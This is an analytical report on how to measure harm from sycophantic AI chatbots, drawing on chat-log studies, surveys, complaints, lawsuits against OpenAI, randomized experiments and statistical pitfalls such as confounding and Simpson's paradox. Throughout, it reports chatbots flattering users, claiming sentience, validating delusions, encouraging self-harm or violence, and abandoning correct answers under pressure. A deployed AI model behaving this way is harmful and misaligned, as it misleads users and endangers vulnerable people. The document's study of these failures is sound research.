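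The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT‑4o. A Gemini model checked the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560. Two researchers reviewed every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones.

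In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2%, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. The paper gives the share of sycophantic messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both totals include replies that sum up what the user just said, which a good listener also does, so the 37.5% figure is better evidence of flattery.

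The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases where users expressed violent thoughts. The paper gives the rate at which they encouraged violence as 17% in one passage and 33.3% in others.

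Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may write more of them.

These findings do not show how common delusional conversations are, and Moore and colleagues do not claim they do. They recruited people because they had suffered harm, so the 19 logs would look the same whether this happened to one user in 1,000 or one in a million. The study also has no comparison group of ordinary users. If GPT‑4o also told ordinary users in a third of its replies that their ideas were historic, that habit alone could not explain why these 19 people developed delusions and most users did not.

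Collecting more cases this way would not produce a rate either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, but nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and never contacted the project.

Medical records can be used to calculate a rate because the total number of patients is known. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on "AI psychosis", summarises a study in JAMA Psychiatry of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. The researchers searched the patients' notes for words related to AI, narrowed the results to people with a psychosis diagnosis and read those records. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or about 1 in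 7,700. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already held. The true number may be higher, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone mentions it. The rate also does not estimate the risk to chatbot users, because it covers patients at one medical centre, many of whom may never have used a chatbot.

### How many people ask chatbots for personal help

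Surveys can estimate how many people turn to chatbots with the kinds of problem where flattery does most damage. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports on a YouGov survey of 4,268 American adults who use the internet, conducted in May 2026. The survey found that 27% used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. YouGov put further questions to 1,000 of these users, with a margin of error of 3.68 points, and Washington Post journalists helped to write the questionnaire. A third of these users considered their AI a friend, and 31% had used it for help with family issues, a group that would be about 8% of all internet-using adults.

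The 27% figure is too broad to measure how many people seek help, because it includes people who use AI to amuse themselves. Shimabukuro (2026) contrasts it with a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

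Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a far higher number from a third survey, conducted for George Mason University, in which 53.6% of 507 adults used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Random sampling error for a sample this size is about four points in either direction, so most of the gap must come from the wording of the questions or from who agreed to answer. Someone who asks for a breathing exercise before a job interview might answer yes to George Mason's question and no to Pew's. Pew's 10% is the best of these estimates for emotional help, because its question is narrower and its sample is the largest.

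All three surveys covered only adults, although several of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern teenagers.

### What complaints and lawsuits contain

Americans can complain about an assistant to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, and journalists can request copies. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes complaints about ChatGPT obtained this way, including some about mental illness. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints against major AI companies in an FTC database, including some about poor service and deceptive practices. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo wrote, so nearly all dissatisfied users must have complained elsewhere or not at all.

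Lawsuits contain more detail because plaintiffs often have the chat history. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a case in which Michael Lines claims that he repeatedly told ChatGPT he was taking medication for bipolar disorder, and that it still validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ. The chat history can show what a user had told the assistant before it agreed with him, which a one-line complaint rarely does.

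Lawsuits can also reveal harm to someone who never used the assistant. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*, the complaint includes a screenshot of ChatGPT's reply to her question about whether an autopsy could detect a poison: "This is a critical question, and you're asking it for exactly the right reason." Prosecutors had dropped the criminal charges against her for lack of evidence. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports another case, in which a woman alleges that GPT‑4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him stalk her. If the allegations are true, both users were getting what they wanted, so a company that monitored only users' ratings and regret would probably have missed the harm.

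Some complaints describe events inside OpenAI. The stalking victim alleges that OpenAI flagged the man's account as a threat and that a staff member restored it the next day. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT‑4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. If these cases proceed, the plaintiffs can seek documents that would confirm or refute such claims, but a settlement can end that search early. An earlier case against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot company, settled before the court decided whether the claims were sound, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

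The claims in these lawsuits are one side's allegations until a court tests them. A plaintiff's lawyer will quote the worst replies from months of conversation, and the company may quote the replies that recommended a doctor. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 over his death at 16. OpenAI denies responsibility and says his misuse of ChatGPT contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Many plaintiffs had other troubles at the time, so even a complete and shocking chat history may not show what caused the harm.

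The number of lawsuits depends on which kinds are counted. Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges* counted eight wrongful death suits against OpenAI in January 2026. In February, a California court brought together 12 cases, including claims about ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. Three more suits were filed on behalf of individuals that month, two of them alleging AI-induced psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

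Adding these numbers together would count some events more than once. For example, the suit over 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey is one of the seven from November and also appears in the motion to coordinate the California cases, as summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one murder-suicide in Connecticut led to two suits, and that a federal judge allowed both to continue. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) describes 30 suits filed on one day over a single attack. They allege that ChatGPT helped the attacker to plan, so not all of them would belong in a count of sycophancy cases.

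News stories, lawsuits and donated chats that describe similar experiences may be describing some of the same people. Brooks, for example, told his story to the New York Times, was one of the November plaintiffs, and helped put Moore and colleagues in touch with participants.

### A method from drug safety

Drug regulators face a similar problem with reports of suspected side effects, because they often don't know how many people took the drug or how many had the side effect and never reported it. One of their screening methods, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), needs neither number because it compares the mix of reports. Applied to assistants, it is the share of one assistant's complaints that mention a given problem, divided by the same share for all other assistants.

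| | Complaints that mention harmful validation | Other complaints | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 | 15% |
| All others | c = 50 | d = 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

Harmful validation therefore makes up three times as large a share of complaints about this assistant. To see how much of that could be chance, an analyst can calculate a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale:

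ln(PRR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))

Here the interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio would be much less certain with only 200 complaints in total, about as many as FedScoop found. If 6 of 40 complaints about one assistant mentioned harmful validation, compared with 8 of 160 about the others, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from 1.1 to 8.2.

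Someone also has to decide which complaints describe harmful validation, since few people will use that term. The people who classify the complaints should not know which assistant each one concerns, or they may find more flattery in complaints about an assistant they already suspect.

A ratio of 3 does not mean that the assistant is three times as dangerous. If it has 600 million users and the others have 500 million combined, it receives 0.05 complaints about harmful validation per million users and they receive 0.10. Its rate is then half theirs, even though its PRR is 3.

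Unrelated complaints also change the ratio. If a billing fault brought in 400 more complaints about the first assistant, harmful validation would fall to 30 of 600, or 5%, and the ratio would drop to 1, even though the assistant's advice had not changed.

### How publicity alone can triple the ratio

News coverage prompts people to report experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves or not recognised. James, who lives in upstate New York, believed that ChatGPT was alive and was still convinced he had to rescue it when he read the New York Times article about Brooks. He told reporters, in the story that KIOS carried, that he had thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me."

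Suppose the assistant in the example had received 179 complaints, of which nine mentioned harmful validation. That is 5%, the same share as for the other assistants, so the ratio is 1. A newspaper then publishes an article about one of its users, and 21 more people recognise their own experience in it and complain. The assistant now has 30 such complaints out of 200, and the ratio has risen to 3. All 21 people may be telling the truth about harm that happened months earlier. But the assistant hasn't become worse, and users of its rivals may have had just as many bad experiences without an article to prompt them to complain.

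An analyst can use dates to help tell whether publicity or a change to the model caused the rise in complaints. If publicity caused it, the new complaints should cluster after the article, and many should concern conversations from long before it. If a change to the model caused it, the conversations should date mostly from after the change. The simplest check is to recalculate the ratio using only complaints filed before the first news story. In this example it would fall back to 1. If it was already close to 3, the rise would need an explanation other than publicity.

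## Experiments that follow users over time

The dates of complaints can help separate publicity from a change in the model, but they can't show that flattery harmed the people who complained. Usage data has the same problem. Heavily flattered users may be less satisfied with their friends than other users are, but perhaps they were already dissatisfied and went looking for an assistant that would agree with them. The data shows only a total:

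observed difference = effect of flattery + difference that would have existed anyway.

Random assignment removes the last term, apart from chance. If researchers toss a coin to decide who gets the flattering assistant, lonely people and heavy users end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant caused the difference. The researchers can then check whether ratings, return visits and other signals a company could collect would have revealed the harm.

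### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how much more models affirm people than other humans do. The version Science published in March 2026 covers 11 models, including GPT‑4o, and 11,587 queries. The queries were ordinary requests for advice, posts from r/AmITheAsshole (a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong), and statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one had sent a document.

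The main result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is easy to misread. On the advice questions, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The paper labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests that the 48 is in percentage points and that models endorsed the action about 87% of the time. With a relative increase of 48%, they would have endorsed it about 58% of the time.

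These rates also leave out replies that took no clear position, so for a typical model the advice figure counts only 885 of its replies to 3,027 questions. On the Reddit posts, models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Humans did so in none, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The pattern held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead of the forum's.

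### Eight rounds about a real conflict

To test how such replies affect people, Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 participants for a live chat about a past conflict. They turned away 881 who had no conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as having excluded someone. After attention checks, 800 remained. Each discussed their conflict with a version of GPT‑4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, or with one instructed to treat them as unjustified. They then answered questions on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

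| Outcome | Sycophantic minus non-sycophantic | 95% interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −10% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | +13% |

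A company that collected only the last three measures would have preferred the assistant that left people less willing to apologise. The same conflict appears in the thumbs data from Claude, but those replies were not assigned at random.

In the experiments with invented dilemmas, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than answering on a scale, although nobody sent these messages.

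A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how far a reply shifted people's judgements, so software that searched for gushing language would miss replies that flatter in a neutral tone. Participants also described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as the other one. This misjudgement may be one reason users seldom object to flattery.

The main weakness is that the study compared an assistant that always takes people's side with one that tells them they behaved unacceptably, which is at least as unusual. The difference of 1.03 combines the effects of both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and report that participants often read neutral replies as approval. A company that compares an ordinary release with a slightly more flattering one should therefore expect smaller effects.

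### Three weeks of personal advice

In May 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, added a neutral comparison. It reported five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. The researchers preregistered all five, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Cheng and another member of her team are co-authors, so this is not a fully independent check.

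The sycophantic assistant was again GPT‑4o with instructions to agree. The neutral assistant was GPT‑4o without those instructions, and a second pass removed any validating language from its replies.

Three of the studies each covered a single occasion. In one, 228 people said they valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI. In another, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the assistants, and the sycophantic one gave more of both kinds of support but no more practical information. In the third, 592 people had a similar conversation and then predicted how a talk with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26). The d values are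 the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

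Participants usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19), and participants with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family. The difference appeared early and persisted, so the study is better evidence of a quick, lasting shift than of one that grows over time.

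Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistants had the same effect. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The team had named four primary outcomes, and only the preference for advice from AI changed significantly. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well participants felt other people understood them, on their intellectual humility, or on whether they rated themselves above others. Satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure. The group without an assistant did not take the weekly surveys, so the 0.19-point gap could mean that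 the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it.

Participants rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful throughout the three weeks. They also felt better after using it and intended more strongly to follow its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Collecting the same rating for longer would therefore not have exposed the problem. The researchers found the fall in satisfaction only because they also asked about the rest of people's lives, which a company could also do in a follow-up survey.

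In the last study, which tested preference directly, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants. Asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say they felt understood, but no more likely to mention useful advice. OpenAI had relied partly on side-by-side preferences when it released the flattering GPT‑4o update, and a majority like this would have counted in the update's favour.

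Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral assistant did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions in their Science study, but this result suggests that part of the large effect they found came from the disapproving assistant making people doubt themselves.

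### Accuracy, approval and opinion

Both teams used GPT‑4o, a model from 2024. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used the newer GPT‑5.4-mini in four styles, one of which was its ordinary behaviour. In the "objective" style, the model was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. In the other two, it was told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

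The researchers first tested all four styles on benchmarks. Then 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with an AI assistant using one randomly assigned style.

| Style | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault | Discussions that changed the user's opinion rating | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
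|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

All four styles scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which no user argued back, so the accuracy gap in the table came from giving in to users who did, not from a difference in knowledge.

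Participants trusted the objective style less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). They also rated it less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three styles. The assistant was instructed to stay respectful when using the objective style, but Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from disagreement, so a more tactful assistant might have lost less approval.

The ordinary style kept a correct answer under pressure about 60% of the time and the strongly sycophantic style about 9%, but people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. This is more worrying for anyone who monitors a product, because ratings might not reveal sycophancy. With only about 50 people per style, though, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The length of the discussions did not reveal the sycophancy either, since people averaged between 3.3 and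 3.6 exchanges with every style.

The styles did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. People lost confidence more often with the objective style than with the ordinary one, but the evidence for any overall difference between styles in loss of confidence was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence could be healthy for someone who had been too sure, but the proposals were contested and had no agreed answer to check against. The study measured accuracy only on the benchmarks, so it does not show whether people who used the objective assistant ended up with truer beliefs.

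In a separate experiment, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails. People given the objective style added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary style. Their writing improved slightly with either style, and final quality did not differ significantly between the two. Flattery therefore did no detectable harm on this task, but bad advice can do little harm to a short complaint about the wrong headphones.

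### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and MIT ran a trial alongside OpenAI's study of emotional use that lasted longer than any of these experiments. The trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

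None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, described some differences between conditions, so accounts based on it are out of date. In the revised version, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The researchers did not assign that extra use. Suppose someone's relationship ends in the second week. By the fourth week, they may be lonelier and may have spent more evenings talking to ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT did not affect their loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not solve this, because the breakup came later. To test the effect of heavy use, the researchers would have had to assign the amount, for example by asking one group to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and another for thirty.

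The lack of significant effects does not show that flattery is harmless, because the trial did not assign people to more or less flattering assistants. The trial could also have missed a modest effect of voice. If the groups were equal in size, about 327 people used each of the three modes, and a simple comparison of two groups would miss a true difference of d = 0.2 about a quarter of the time. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce that risk.

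The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with others who played word games. Over three weeks, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health, though its users reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks.

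Harm could take longer than a month to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But the study did not use random assignment, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for the second survey.

### Signals that the experiments test

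| Study | Length | Participants | Main outcome | Signal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One chat of eight rounds | 800 | More certain of being right, less willing to repair the conflict | Immediate trust and intended return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, long study | 12 chats in three weeks | 1,364 | More inclined to ask AI for advice, slightly less satisfied with social contact | Repeated ratings and a shift away from other support |
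| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Three short chats | 500 | 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant | Side-by-side preference |
| Naveed and Fain | One session | 200 for opinions, 198 for writing | Lower approval of the objective style, no significant difference in opinion change or writing quality | Immediate ratings and conversation length |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | 981 | No significant effect of voice or topic | Self-reported dependence, without assigned flattery |

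The best-supported conclusion is that people give higher immediate ratings to an assistant that agrees with them than to one that disagrees, so a rise in ratings is poor evidence that advice has improved. Ratings are also a poor way to detect increasing agreeableness, because they may hardly change when an already agreeable assistant becomes much more so.

The evidence on whether users return to a sycophantic assistant is weaker. Participants in the Science experiments said they would be more likely to use it again, but the experiments did not track whether they did. The three-week study could not test this either, because it paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations, which gave participants a reason to come back even if they had tired of the flattery.

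The shift toward asking an assistant for advice is the closest result to evidence of dependence. But it does not show that the assistant replaced other support, and users of the sycophantic assistant spent about as much time with other people as users of the neutral one. None of the experiments that assigned users to a flattering assistant tested whether they tried to cut down on using it and failed.

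Delayed judgements and regret remain largely untested. The three-week study repeated its questions, but its main results do not include what people thought of a piece of advice after seeing its consequences. It was also far too small to study signs of regret. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions, often with regret, in 0.018% of Claude conversations. At that rate, all 12,766 conversations in the five studies would contain about two cases. The rate would probably be higher for the risky topics in the three-week study, but even ten times as many cases would be too few to compare three assistants.

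None of the experiments tested theme analysis or outside complaints. Researchers could test theme analysis on data they already have by running a classifier on the conversations and checking whether it ranks the sycophantic assistant as more sycophantic. They would know which assistant each user was assigned, so they could check the classifier's results against a correct answer, which analysts of real traffic lack.

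### Paid participants and instructed flattery

Participants in these experiments mostly talked to an assistant because they were paid to. In ordinary use, a person annoyed by a frank assistant can switch to another, so flattery could raise return rates more than the experiments suggest. On the other hand, people in a real crisis may check a flattering answer with a friend, which a participant in a 20-minute survey has little reason to do.

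The choice of topics also affects the results. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to discuss questionable decisions four times a week. Many users never discuss such things with an assistant, so the effect on an average user is probably smaller than in the study. Cheng and colleagues sensibly avoided distressing participants by choosing fairly low-stakes conflicts, and told them afterwards which kind of assistant they had used. But this choice of conflicts leaves out the most serious cases.

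The instructed flattery was fairly realistic in quantity, since Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did at the time. It was less realistic in how it was applied, because every participant in a group got an assistant with the same instructions. A model trained on approval might learn to treat some users differently, as in the 2024 simulation by Williams and colleagues, where the assistant encouraged harm only among the susceptible 2% of users. In the three-week study, the main effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI advice. This offers some reassurance about flattery applied evenly, but it does not show what happens when a model targets particular users.

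A company could run a more realistic experiment by randomly giving some consenting users a less sycophantic version of its assistant, so that nobody received more flattery than usual. It would then compare the groups' ratings, return visits, pushback, regret and follow-up answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in distorted actions from 0.018% to 0.009% of conversations, it would need about 260,000 independent conversations in each group, even if its software recognised every case. That is 20 times as many as Ibrahim and colleagues collected in all five studies, but a service with 100 million conversations a day handles enough for both groups in about eight minutes.

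## Selection bias and confounding in usage data

Until a company runs an experiment that assigns flattery at random, analysts depend on usage data, which can mislead them through confounding. Heavily flattered users who fare badly may already have been in trouble before they opened the app. The data may also have selection bias, because heavily flattered users who fare well may leave fewer records.

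### The causal question

A company needs to know whether the same users would have been better off with a less flattering assistant. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a quarrel with her sister, the assistant tells her she was right, and she stops speaking to her sister. Nobody can observe what she would have done after a franker reply. Researchers can only estimate an average effect by comparing people who got flattering replies with otherwise similar people who got franker ones.

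Finding similar people to compare is the hard part. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant for advice, and 1,000 of them are in a personal crisis. The assistant heavily flatters 40% of the people in crisis and 10% of everyone else. Whatever the assistant said, 30% of the people in crisis and 5% of everyone else fall out with someone close to them over the next month.

| | Heavily flattered | Not heavily flattered |
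|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 120 of 400 fall out (30%) | 180 of 600 fall out (30%) |
| Not in crisis | 45 of 900 fall out (5%) | 405 of 8,100 fall out (5%) |
| Everyone | 165 of 1,300 fall out (12.7%) | 585 of 8,700 fall out (6.7%) |

Heavily flattered users are almost twice as likely to fall out with someone, even though the flattery had no effect. An analyst could discover this by comparing people in crisis only with each other, but would need to know which users are in crisis.

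Other factors can also affect both the flattery and the outcome. One is the topic. Claude was sycophantic unusually often in chats about relationships, and a troubled relationship may end badly whatever an assistant says. Another is the model version. A new release may flatter less and also give better advice, so users could fare better for either reason.

OpenAI said that an assistant's memory of earlier chats sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the users whose assistants remember the most chats may be those who have nobody else to confide in, and they might have fared worse with any assistant.

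Adjusting for all these factors can also mislead, because some of them are partly results of flattery. If a user loses friends in March because of flattering advice, she will look isolated in April. An analyst who compares her only with users who are equally isolated in April will remove some of the harm from the estimate. It is safer to adjust for what users were like before the flattery began.

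### Whose conversations analysts see

Missing conversations can create a pattern that does not exist among users as a whole. Suppose that half of 1,000 replies are flattering, and that 20% of the replies in each half contain an error the user notices. Users rate a reply 20% of the time if it flatters them or they notice an error in it, and 5% of the time otherwise. This produces ratings for 100 flattering replies, 20 of which contain an error, and 40 plain replies, 20 of which contain an error. An analyst with only the rated replies would conclude that flattering replies contain errors far less often (20% versus 50%), although the true figure is 20% for both.

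Rated conversations seem to be unusual. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, signs that users had adopted a false belief appeared in about 1% of rated interactions in August 2025, but in 0.048% of a random sample from December. Some of that twentyfold gap may be a real decline over four months. The researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of data directly, because people may be more likely to rate chats that went very well or very badly.

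The error can also be large for ordinary quality scores. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system whose feedback implied that 34% of its answers were good, when the corrected figure was 83%. The corrected figure comes from an earlier document describing their own method, so it is not an independent check.

People who stop using an assistant also disappear from its data. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users like a flattering release and 300 dislike it. If half of the 300 leave, approval among the remaining users rises from 70% to 82% without anyone changing their mind. Some of the Reddit users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery moved to other assistants, so the people who remained were probably more tolerant of it on average.

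Users' choice of assistant also complicates comparisons between companies. Someone who wants harsh criticism of her novel may choose an assistant known for frankness and tell it not to spare her feelings. That assistant's logs will contain many frank replies and many conversations with users who tolerate frankness. Sharma and colleagues expect rates of disempowerment potential to differ between companies because models behave differently and attract different users.

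Measures of vulnerability depend on what users disclose. If 5% of users are in distress and one in five of them mentions it, an analyst sees distress in 1% of users. If a warmer model leads two in five to mention it, the figure doubles to 2%, even though no more users are distressed. A warmer model could therefore appear to attract vulnerable users or even make users vulnerable.

Companies do not keep or analyse every conversation. Anthropic keeps rated Claude chats longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated chats to study changes over time. In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, among others. The study therefore omitted any conversation in which a user uploaded screenshots of a partner's messages and asked who was in the wrong.

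### A flattery rate that rises as the assistant improves

Even with complete data and a perfect classifier, a change in topics can reverse a trend. A new release could make an assistant less flattering in every kind of chat, yet the overall rate of flattery could still rise if more people start asking about relationships and those chats contain more flattery than others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
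| Flattery in relationship chats | 25% | 20% |
| Flattery in other chats | 5% | 4% |
| Relationship chats as a share of use | 10% | 40% |
| Overall flattery rate | 7.0% | 10.4% |

The overall rate is an average weighted by how common each kind of chat is. It rises from 0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 5% = 7.0% before the release to 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 4% = 10.4% afterwards, even though the rate falls within each kind of chat. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

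An analyst can separate the two changes by holding the mix of topics constant. With the old mix, the new release would have a flattery rate of 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 4% = 5.6%, a fifth lower than the old release's rate. With the new mix, the old release would have had a rate of 13.0%, so the new release's rate is again a fifth lower.

The rise from 7% to 10.4% still matters because it means 34,000 more flattering conversations in every million. The 10.4% figure is the right one for planning support for affected users, but the comparison with a constant mix is the right one for judging the release.

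But holding the mix of topics constant can hide an effect of the assistant. People may have asked more about their relationships partly because earlier answers were flattering. If so, the comparison leaves out that part of flattery's effect. Randomly assigning users to the old and new releases would show whether the new one changes what they ask about.

### The rise in Claude's rated conversations

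The trend in *Who's in Charge?* shows how hard it is to separate these explanations in real data. Sharma and colleagues classified about 43,000 rated interactions from each month between October 2024 and October 2025, plus 6,475 from part of November. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The paper presents this as a trend in rated chats and treats its causes as uncertain. In their lay summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, Sharma and colleagues write only that disempowerment potential "has increased over time". A reader could easily think this applies to all Claude conversations, or conclude that Claude had become worse.

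The six riskiest subjects, which include mental health and personal relationships, all became more common in the rated chats, while software development became less common. Disempowerment potential also rose within the risky subjects, so the change in topics explains at most part of the overall rise, unlike in the invented example. The mix of chats within those subjects may also have changed. For example, "personal relationships" could include both choosing a birthday present and deciding whether to leave a violent partner, and the second kind of chat may have become more common.

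New models are an obvious possible cause of the sharp increase, which came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues point out that the increase was gradual, over several months, so the release alone cannot fully explain it. This is only weak evidence against the models, though, because users may have taken weeks to switch to them and longer to discover what the models would agree to. Comparing chats with old and new models within the same month would be more informative, although users who switch early may differ from those who wait.

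Claude's users may have changed. Signs of vulnerability rose more than signs of reliance, attachment or treating Claude as an authority, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated chats by November 2025. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become so much harder, because they would not expect vulnerability across the population to follow such a clear trend. That is reasonable for the population, but Claude's users could still have become more vulnerable on average if people who joined in 2025 had more troubles than earlier users.

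If users told Claude more about themselves over time, the data would show much the same trend. Someone who had used Claude for a year might trust it enough to mention a divorce she would have left out before. The conversation would then count as one with a vulnerable user, and Claude would have more chances to pass judgement on her husband. In this case the higher vulnerability rate would be misleading, but some of the extra disempowerment potential could be real.

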